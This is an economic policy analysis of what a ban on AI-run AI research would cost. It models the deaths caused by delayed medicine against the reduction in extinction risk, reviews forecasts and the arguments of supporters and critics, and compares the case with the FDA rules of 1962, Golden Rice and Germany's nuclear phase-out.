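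As people get richer, extra income matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop accepting a risk of extinction in return for growth from AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. When that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, and people should go on for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, they shouldn't start in either case.

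Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a single risk at the start, and allows AI to lengthen lives. The table shows the highest risk that he finds worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Many economists use values of γ above 1. With a γ of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because the benefit a person can get from wealth is limited. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because a lower death rate directly offsets it. By this reasoning, a ban does much more harm by delaying medicine than by delaying income, at least to people in rich countries. People who can't afford decent food or housing gain much more from growth and might reasonably accept more risk for it.

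### Forecasts of AI's effect on growth

AI has added little to output so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy with and without the construction of data centres. The construction raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Adding the stock market boom brought the total to 0.6%. Higher productivity would matter more in the long run, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on productivity is still small.

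*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several widely differing forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth. The low estimate, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that AI would add 0.12 percentage points a year. At the high end, the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. RAND, an American research institute, simulated the years 2025 to 2045 and found that an economy that adopted AI agents could grow 3.8 percentage points faster than one with only narrow AI tools.

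Much of the disagreement is about inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that Acemoglu and another pair of economists, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, used the same formula and reached very different answers because they made different assumptions. The most extreme forecasts need several things to go right at once. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list five:

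- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things it automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- Automated research makes technology advance explosively.

They consider growth above 10% within 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. Even growth of 4.7% would make people twice as rich in 15 years. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* is more open to the possibility of explosive growth. Its economic model still produced very fast growth after the modellers added several obstacles, and they now think such growth could happen in more situations than they previously thought.

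A ban on self-improvement would most directly affect the last of the five conditions. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) attribute little growth up to 2030 to faster research, because much research still requires physical work. Automated research raises output per worker by well under 1% in all three of their scenarios. They call this a lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

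Self-improvement affects their results more through what AI can do in ordinary jobs. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents their estimates that AI will raise American GDP in 2030 by 1.6% in a modest scenario, 8.3% in a substantial one and 32% in an extreme one. It says the extreme scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI. GDP would be $44.4 trillion in that scenario, compared with $36.3 trillion in the substantial one. If a ban led to the substantial scenario instead of the extreme one, it would cost the United States about $8 trillion in 2030, or 18% of GDP in the extreme scenario.

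Workers as a whole would lose none of that $8 trillion, because all of it goes to owners of capital, such as shareholders. Workers earn about $20 trillion in both scenarios, since their share of income is 56.1% in the substantial scenario and 45.2% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, almost a fifth of knowledge workers are also unemployed. Governments could choose to tax the owners and share out the money.

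The $8 trillion is also near the top of what a ban could cost by 2030. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios, and some economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment. If AI is on course for the substantial scenario anyway, a ban would give up only part of the 8.3%. Companies could still get much of that gain by making better use of the models they have.

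### A total for a ban on self-improvement

The delay formula gives an estimate of the deaths that a ban covering only AI-run AI research would cause. The example below assumes that all countries obey the ban and that it lasts until the benefit arrives. Every input is an assumption, though some have more evidence than others.

| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress without the ban, divided by the pace with it (a/b) | 1.61 | METR's central estimate for Anthropic, with AI causing 80% of the speed-up |
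| Wait for the benefit at the present pace (T) | 5 years | Chosen for the example |
| Share of the wait that depends on AI progress (s) | 0.5 | Between the middle and high cases for new drugs |
| Deaths averted once the benefit arrives | A tenth of 62 million a year | Chosen for the example |

The ban delays the benefit by 0.5 × 5 × (1.61 − 1), or about 1.5 years. The benefit would save 6.2 million lives a year, so the delay results in about 9.5 million deaths.

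Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. If every death counts equally, 9.5 million deaths are as bad as a 0.12% chance of extinction. A ban that lowered the risk by more than 0.12 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.8%, would therefore save more lives on average than it lost. Supporters who think AI has even a few per cent chance of killing everyone will find a reduction of that size easy to believe, but people who think the chance is close to zero, or that a ban wouldn't reduce it, will not.

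The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Low value | Deaths | High value | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/b | 1.08 | 1.2 million | 2.1 | 17 million |
| T | 2 years | 3.8 million | 15 years | 28 million |
| s | 0.1 | 1.9 million | 0.6 | 11 million |
| Share of deaths averted | 1% | 0.9 million | 50% | 47 million |

The share of deaths averted matters most and has the least evidence behind it. As it rises from 1% to 50%, the drop in extinction risk needed for the ban to break even rises from 0.01 to 0.58 percentage points. Better measurements of Anthropic's research speed would narrow the range of the total much less than knowing whether AI will cure heart disease. About 10,000 more people would die under the ban if all four inputs took their low values, and about 300 million more if all four took their high values.

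Five years is probably too short a wait for new medicines, since a drug that enters its first trial today would take about eight years to reach patients. In the earlier middle case for a new drug, where T is 15 years and s is 0.3, the ban delays the benefit by 2.7 years and leads to 17 million additional deaths. A two-year ban would cause smaller losses than either estimate. If it ended while researchers were still waiting for better AI, it would delay the benefit by about nine months and lead to 4.7 million additional deaths.

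Longer lifespans change the total less than one might expect. Bostrom's 1,400-year lives would require medicine to cut the yearly death rate by about 91%, from 0.76% to about 0.07%. The same 1.5-year delay would then lead to about 86 million deaths that the medicine would have prevented, and to offset these deaths the ban would have to lower the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. Counting years of life instead of deaths doesn't raise that threshold. Each person who dies because of the delay loses about 1,400 years instead of 40, but everyone who survives it gets the treatment and would also lose about 1,400 years in a later extinction.

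For less dramatic medicine, counting years of life instead of deaths favours the ban, because most people who die are old. If the medicine gave each person it saved another ten years, 9.5 million deaths would mean the loss of 95 million years of life. Extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people, or 328 billion years in total. The ban would then break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by only 0.03 percentage points.

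Lost income adds to the ban's cost. If the ban also delayed a rise in economic growth from 2% to 4.7% a year by the same 1.5 years, the economy would then be about 4% smaller than without the ban. For the United States, that is about $3,600 per person per year at today's incomes, or $36,000 over ten years. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. At that rate, the ten-year loss equals the value of avoiding a 0.36% risk of death.

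Adding this to the 0.12 points for deaths would raise the break-even reduction to about half a percentage point for Americans. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that growth would rise by an unusually large amount and that this rise depends on better AI as much as the medicine does. Still, it shows that counting only deaths can leave out a large part of what a ban would give up.

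### A ban in one country

If the United States alone banned AI self-improvement, developers elsewhere could continue, and the world's loss would depend on how fast they progressed without American companies to follow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

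If the rival could keep up a pace of 1.9 by itself while American progress fell to 1.18, the rival would take the lead after about 11 to 21 months. From then on, the best AI in the world would be four to eight months behind where it would have been without the ban, however long the ban lasted. With the other inputs from the worked example, that delay would result in 2 to 4 million deaths instead of 9.5 million.

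But a rival that needs a year to cover what the leader covered in four to eight months is slower when it has nobody to copy. Its pace would then be between 0.6 and 1.3, compared with the leader's 1.9 without the ban and 1.18 with it. American companies might therefore keep their lead even under the ban, and the world would lose nearly as much as if every country had joined. Both the lead and the catch-up time are judgements, so neither outcome can be ruled out.

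The country with the ban would keep many of the benefits. Its patients could take drugs discovered abroad, and its companies could rent foreign models, unless the law also banned possessing or using those models. It would lose profits, tax revenue and eventually some influence over how the most capable systems behave. Going by Furman's estimates, the effect on construction would be fairly small, and data centres could keep serving customers. A fall in share prices could do more damage, since the stock market boom accounts for about half of what AI investment has added to American output.

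Researchers and investors could move abroad within months. Data centres would take longer, because they need power, buildings and many chips. Bostrom warns that a pause could push development towards less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states. If the ban exempted national security, it could also push work from civilian companies into the military, where research would be less open and safety research perhaps less competent.

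A ban in one country would therefore cause fewer deaths than a worldwide one, but it might also prevent much less harm. If it caused 3 million deaths, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by only 0.04 percentage points to save as many lives, in expectation, as it lost. It could fail to achieve even that reduction if less careful people did the same research elsewhere.

A short delay is less likely to drive work abroad, because the leader can resume before its rival catches up. Gan models a laboratory that may reach each stage of AI development up to a year late. It first puts all its computing into safety research, then develops new models on the original schedule and uses any spare computing for safety. With pessimistic assumptions about how productive safety research is, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from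 AI services over five years. With more optimistic assumptions, a 7.5-month delay keeps the risk within the limit he sets, and customers lose about 4%. The 75% is an example from the AI Futures Project, and people who think the danger is much smaller would see less reason to give up those services. The delay would also give less protection than Gan calculates if a ban on self-improvement stopped the laboratory from using AI for safety research.

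## Whether supporters undercount the costs and critics overstate them

Campaigners for and against a ban seldom quantify what would be lost. One prominent supporter of strict limits expects people to keep "nearly all" of AI's benefits, while one opponent thinks the consequences of a ban would be "catastrophic". Both judgements depend on which benefits count, who would still be doing research and how long the ban would last. Economists have measured the cost of a few earlier bans and delays years afterwards, which makes it possible to check how accurate such warnings have been.

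### Aguirre's claim

In *Close the Gates* (2024), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that people can get "nearly all of the benefits we really want from AI" without general systems much more capable than the best of September 2024. He wants an indefinite cap on the computing used to train any one neural network, and a second limit on how fast a network may run. His example of a training cap is 10^26 operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4.

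He starts by noting that people had done little with the models they already had. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". Specialised systems need far less computing. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. A general model could call on many such tools, and people could read the messages that pass between them.

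Aguirre uses the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending hunger and providing clean water, for the benefits "we really want". He thinks AI under the cap is probably enough to achieve these. He then lists nine things that might need AI above the cap. Three are almost purely good: curing most diseases, reversing ageing, and new energy sources such as fusion. Four, including redesigned organisms and molecular manufacturing, could do as much harm as good. The last two, superhuman advice and superhuman planning, would in his view amount to AI telling people what to do. The main losses would therefore be cures, longer lives and clean energy, though he expects AI under the cap to achieve many of these too, more slowly.

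Much of this is right. Clean water, cheaper routine care and the drugs already in trials hardly depend on better general models, and many laboratories have more hypotheses than they can test. But "nearly all" is a count of goals, and the goals differ enormously in value, so a ban could leave 90% of them achievable and still give up most of the value. In any estimate based on lives saved, most of the value lies in curing diseases and slowing ageing, which are both on the list of things that might need more.

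Saying "more slowly" also concedes most of what a critic would claim, because most of the benefits given up would be delayed rather than lost. Aguirre is more open about this in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, a later version of his argument. He writes that people "may lose surprisingly little", but also that cures for all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He doesn't estimate how much longer they would take.

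AI has advanced a long way since Aguirre proposed his limit. The models that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and found thousands of serious software flaws are far more capable than GPT-4. A cap in 2024 might not have prevented all of this progress, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. He expected and welcomed such improvements.

This makes it hard to apply his claim to a ban on AI-run AI research. His cap would limit computing but let algorithms keep improving. The ban would slow that improvement, so it would give up some of the progress he was counting on. But it would let computing grow, and human researchers could still build models far above his cap, so the ban would probably give up less overall than his proposal.

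### What other campaigners count

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says the treaty would halt dangerous advances while "preserving access to current, safe AI applications". That answers the worry about losing today's tools but not the worry about forgone benefits, which mostly come from applications nobody has built yet.

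The treaty would also stop much more than self-improvement. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, explains that the treaty would ban large training runs, move AI chips into monitored facilities and ban AI research itself, since better algorithms could otherwise keep progress going. Human researchers would have to stop too. In the delay formula, *b* would be close to zero instead of METR's 1.18, so the delay would last nearly as long as the treaty.

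Scher wants a treaty that works, that countries can verify and that doesn't cost much, but he admits that his own draft won't be cheap everywhere. He compares AI with CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that countries agreed to phase out in 1987. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion when he spoke. A company's share value isn't comparable to a market's sales, but the gap is large enough to support his point that much more money is at stake in AI.

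In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, MIRI leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that a delay would lead to deaths if superintelligence were safe. They expect superintelligence to kill "exactly the same people", so on their view the delay causes no additional deaths. The reasoning is valid, but it requires near certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone. If the chance of extinction without a ban is *p*, the delay causes additional deaths only in the remaining 1 − *p* of cases. The earlier worked example put the deaths from a worldwide ban at 9.5 million. Multiplying by 1 − *p* gives about 4.8 million expected deaths at a *p* of 50%, and 475,000 even at 95%.

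Yudkowsky and Soares also point to other ways of helping the sick, such as gene therapy, cancer vaccines and specialised AI. These are worth funding, but researchers would pursue them without a ban too, so they don't reduce what a ban would give up unless it moves money and talent their way. Their other suggestion is to preserve the brains of people who die until medicine can revive them. Nobody has ever revived a preserved brain, and this would offset the loss only if it worked and most dying people used it.

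Both would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, so they evidently think a permanent ban would be an enormous loss.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, is the most careful about ordinary tools. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", the chips, techniques and AI systems that could lead to it. They want every country to ban superintelligence immediately, even if no other country does. But they oppose banning precursors in only one country, because precursors have military, scientific and economic uses. The Sanders–Casar bill, with its list of precursor traits, would impose such a single-country ban.

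They are mainly concerned that a country acting alone would lose power. An international agreement would remove this cost, because no country would fall behind the others. But the scientific benefits would still come late for everyone, and patients in both the United States and China would wait longer for new drugs.

The bill's sponsors say the least about what it would give up. Their September 3 announcement, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists escaped AI agents, broken company promises and possible bioweapons, but mentions no benefit that the bill would delay. Press releases rarely list a bill's drawbacks, though, and Casar has talked about medical breakthroughs elsewhere. Cappelletti quotes a more balanced supporter of the bill, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

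Supporters pay less attention to the safety research that a ban would slow. Lifland does consider it, but he doubts that the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI will show them how to align superintelligence within a year or two. He may well be right, but AI could still be valuable to safety research without achieving that, and a ban without an exemption would remove this help.

Aguirre's own safety plan depends on AI progress. He wants developers to prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as that a person can always shut it down. Today people can do this only for short programs and simple properties, but he expects AI proof software to extend it to complex ones. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof suggest he was right. But a general frontier model wrote them, and his cap might have ruled out models of that kind.

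### Long bans and recoverable benefits

Supporters of a ban give little attention to its length, although many want a long one. Lifland wants many years of slowdown, and Aguirre's cap has no end date. This table shows how far behind AI would be when a ban on AI-run AI research ended, assuming a steady pace of 1.18 under the ban. The middle column assumes the pace without a ban would have stayed at 1.9, and the last column assumes it would have risen by 0.5 each year.

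| Length of the ban | Pace without it stays at 1.9 | Pace without it rises by 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.5 months behind | 5 months behind |
| 5 years | 1.9 years behind | 2.6 years behind |
| 10 years | 3.8 years behind | 5.9 years behind |

A ten-year ban sets AI back ten times as far as a one-year ban if the pace of progress is steady, and 14 times as far if the pace is rising. People who fear self-improvement usually expect the pace to rise quickly. If their forecasts are right, a long ban would give up especially large amounts of progress, but the danger would also be greater.

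Supporters' best answer to all of this is that people can still get a delayed benefit later, but they can't recover from extinction. Aguirre argues that if people wait until superhuman AI is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", whereas rushing might end in everyone's death.

"Almost everyone" is roughly true for a short wait. About 62 million people die each year, so a ten-year wait would exclude some 620 million, or one in 13 of the people alive today. A thirty-year wait would exclude closer to a quarter.

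The answer also works only if the ban ends and waiting reduces the danger. Under a permanent ban nobody recovers the benefit, which is one reason Marcus could accept a long pause and still oppose the Sanders–Casar bill. If safety research made no progress during a temporary ban, people would face the same risk when it ended, having gained only the years in between.

Häggström counts those years as a benefit, because everyone would live longer before a catastrophe. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. In his analogy, the driver loses only time by stopping. The analogy would fit AI better if some of the passengers were seriously ill and on their way to hospital, though their illness still wouldn't justify driving over the edge.

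### What critics count

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the Sanders–Casar bill "a profound mistake" the day it was announced. In ITIF's statement (2026), he argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He said AI's benefits are "already tangible", while many of its most dire risks "remain speculative".

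This comparison is lopsided. The tangible benefits come from AI that already exists, and a ban on AI-run AI research would not affect most of them. The benefits it would delay are in the future, like the risks, and are about as speculative. Castro could fairly object that the Sanders–Casar precursor clause threatens today's systems too, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes that case in detail. But a more narrowly worded bill would avoid this problem.

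Critics also tend to write as if the only alternative to fast progress were no progress. Amodei warned in September that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. Under a ban on AI-run AI research, people would still build AI, but by METR's central estimate, progress that would otherwise take a year would take about 19 months. Amodei was arguing against stopping altogether, so it would be a mistake to apply his warning to a narrower ban. He himself wants a legal limit on self-improvement.

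Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential but hardly argues for it. Amodei's list of benefits in his November essay includes medicine, science and "poverty reduction". Listing poverty reduction without explanation is odd, because much poverty persists for reasons that better AI wouldn't remove, such as war, bad government and a lack of roads. Amodei does better on harms. He writes that AI is capable of "great good *and* great ill", and he spends most of both essays on the ill.

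The boldest claims about speed overlook much of the work that happens outside a computer. An essay from the American Enterprise Institute suggests that AI could run millions of virtual experiments at once and settle in days questions that once took decades, a leap it compares to going from the horse and buggy to the moon landing in a handful of years. It also accepts that this would take vast amounts of new data and energy. That need for data undercuts most of the claim, because collecting it often requires experiments with real materials or patients, which faster thinking does little to shorten. The claim is more realistic for mathematics, where most work needs no physical experiments.

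Some critics leave the harms out by design. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defends "permissionless innovation". The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes his view that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with particular abuses. This rule has worked well for technologies whose harms people could repair, but it is a poor fit for a harm that might be irreversible, such as extinction, which no law can deal with afterwards.

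Benefits and harms often come from the same source, so an estimate that includes one should include the other. A critic who counts the extra GDP in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario as a cost of a ban should subtract something for the unemployment that comes with it.

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) goes furthest, predicting that a Western ban would be "catastrophic" because China, rogue states and criminals would carry on. It responds to a Future of Life Institute statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Most of the predicted cost would come from dangerous people having superintelligence. The essay therefore agrees with supporters of a ban that the technology could be disastrous, but disagrees about who would build it if the West stopped. An agreement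 that also bound China would remove much of the predicted catastrophe, though not the part caused by criminals.

Some opponents of a ban would accept some limits. Jeremy Howard (2026), an AI researcher, would rather open self-improvement to as many people as possible. But he suggests that if labs do want to slow it down, the lab with the best model should stop using that model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The public would lose very little. He thinks the frontier would then stand still "by definition", which seems too strong. A rival could use the best model to build a better one, and the restriction would then apply to the rival, so progress would continue at the pace of whichever lab was second.

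### Discoveries that nobody can list

Critics have a better argument, which is that estimates never include unforeseen discoveries. Developers trained early language models to predict text, and few people expected the same method to produce systems that write working software. Anyone who estimated in 2018 what a ban on language models would give up would have left out most of their current uses.

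Human researchers would still make many of the unforeseen discoveries later, so the same delay applies to them as to the discoveries people can name. Scaling up the estimated deaths gives a rough allowance for this. If unforeseen benefits are as large as the foreseen ones, the 9.5 million deaths in the earlier example become 19 million, and the ban would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.23 percentage points instead of 0.12 to make up for them. That would change few minds among people who think the risk is several per cent. Unforeseen benefits would matter more under a long ban, because people can foresee less the further ahead they look.

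Harms can be unforeseen too. Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and more than forty years passed before anyone worked out that they destroy the ozone layer. Salib adds that lawmakers who focus on one unlikely danger may overlook more serious ones.

### Interests on both sides

Almost everyone in this debate has something to gain. Technology companies help fund ITIF, and Anthropic would lose sales if a ban slowed its next models. On the other side, MIRI and ControlAI rely on donors who share their fears, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book on the subject to sell. The Mindplex essay reflects a philosophical commitment instead. It opposes any ban because it holds that humanity has a cosmic duty to create superintelligent "mind children".

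Interests are a poor guide to who is right, partly because they can favor either side. When Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option of a pause, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a post on a personal blog, noted how convenient this would be for a company with billions of dollars coming in, whose revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. So a reader who wanted to dismiss Anthropic could cite its interests whichever side it took.

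Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve some extra weight. Cerón Uribe backs a bill that would stop much of his employer's work, and ControlAI criticises a domestic data-centre ban that many of its allies like. Both could still be wrong about the size of the losses.

### American drug approval after 1962

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, most of them outside the United States. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The law also required the FDA to approve each new drug before it could be sold. Previously, a company could sell a drug if the agency didn't object in time.

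The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the cost in 1973. He used data from before the law to predict the number of new drugs from the size of the market, then compared the prediction with what happened. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year to about 16. After allowing for the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, he concluded that the law harmed consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on all their drug purchases.

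His method counts the whole unexplained fall as an effect of the law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which was slower to demand similar proof. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research dropped about sixfold in the United States, but also about threefold in Britain. That leaves roughly a twofold drop for American regulation to explain. Companies in both countries had probably used up many of the easier discoveries.

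Peltzman may also have undercounted the benefits. When the FDA applied the new standard to 3,443 older products, it found that 1,051 of them didn't work. Peltzman had thought the market already punished companies that sold ineffective drugs.

Opponents had warned that the law would slow research, and they were right. Some later warnings were too specific. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker began to withdraw it in 1975 because it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining. But a 1981 Norwegian trial supported his view of this type of drug, finding that timolol, a related medicine, cut deaths among heart attack survivors by more than a third. People did die because of the delay, though probably fewer than Wardell thought, and the drug he named would also have done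 harm.

Better evidence comes from the period after 1992, when companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and approve drugs faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, they put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years of life. In this case at least, shortening a delay did much more good than harm.

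Of the three cases here, this is the most like a ban on AI-run AI research. The law slowed the invention of new drugs without stopping it, people went on doing the research, and those who died waiting usually didn't know that a delayed drug could have helped them. The two large differences are that the loss didn't compound, because a new drug doesn't help invent the next one, and that even the worst drug harms only the people exposed to it.

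### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A can blind or kill young children. The inventors had a first version in the laboratory by 1999, but no country allowed farmers to grow it commercially until more than two decades later.

In 2014, Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman used earlier research on how much illness the rice could prevent to estimate that India had lost 1.4 million years of life to the delay over about ten years. They also calculated that, for the delay to make sense, Indian policymakers must have believed that approving the rice carried hidden costs of at least $199 million a year. People can easily misread the first figure as 1.4 million lives, but it corresponds to tens of thousands of children, since a young child who dies loses decades of life.

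The estimate assumes the rice was ready from the early 2000s, which many people dispute. The first version contained little beta-carotene. A version with up to 23 times as much followed in 2005, but breeders then found that a line they had favoured early on yielded less than ordinary rice. The researchers Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that these problems, more than activists or regulators, had kept the rice out of the fields. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, blamed the special rules for genetically modified crops. Both explanations could be right, since strict rules on field trials also slow breeding. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, and a court there halted it in 2024.

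Early warnings greatly overstated how many children Golden Rice could save. In 2000 the cover of *Time* magazine suggested that it could save a million a year. A study in *The Lancet Global Health* later attributed about 106,000 child deaths across all poorer countries in 2013 to vitamin A deficiency. Even if Golden Rice had reached all of those children, it could have saved only about a tenth as many as the cover suggested. The gap is partly due to the vitamin A capsules and measles vaccines that children had received in the meantime.

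Golden Rice is a limited parallel to a ban on AI improving AI, because it is a single product with one known benefit. But the same dispute is likely to recur. If a cure for Alzheimer's arrives late after a ban, critics will blame the ban for the whole delay, and supporters will point out that the cure would have needed years of trials anyway. Estimates also tend to miss that when one solution is late, people improve the others, as they did with vitamin A capsules, which reduces the benefit lost to the delay.

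### Germany's nuclear reactors

Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors after the accident at Japan's Fukushima power station in March 2011, and closed the last three in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated what the first closures cost. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from power plants and used it to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity.

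The 2019 draft of "The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" put the cost at about $12 billion a year, with more than 70% of it coming from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The version published in 2022 gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion, still mostly from deaths. The result depends on how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes and on the monetary value assigned to a life. Defenders of the closures also argue that shutting reactors helped wind and solar power expand, while the estimate assumes that expansion would have happened anyway.

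Before the closures, much of the public warning was about power cuts, but hardly any followed. The average customer lost power for about 15 minutes in 2011 and for less than 11 minutes in 2020. Deaths from coal smoke turned out to be the largest cost, although they received far less attention.

Germany's nuclear phase-out shut down technology that people were already using, so it resembles the Sanders–Casar precursor clause more than a ban on AI-run AI research. All three accept a steady, less visible loss to reduce a small chance of disaster. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the closures would seem worthwhile only to policymakers who greatly overestimated the danger of nuclear accidents. They could judge that danger because reactors had been running for decades with few accidents, but there is no comparable record for self-improving AI.

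When Germany closed its nuclear plants, most of the damage came from the coal power that replaced them. Under a ban on AI-run AI research, the legal replacement would be human researchers, who are slower but no more dangerous. The equivalent of coal would be the same research done in countries or companies that took less care with it.
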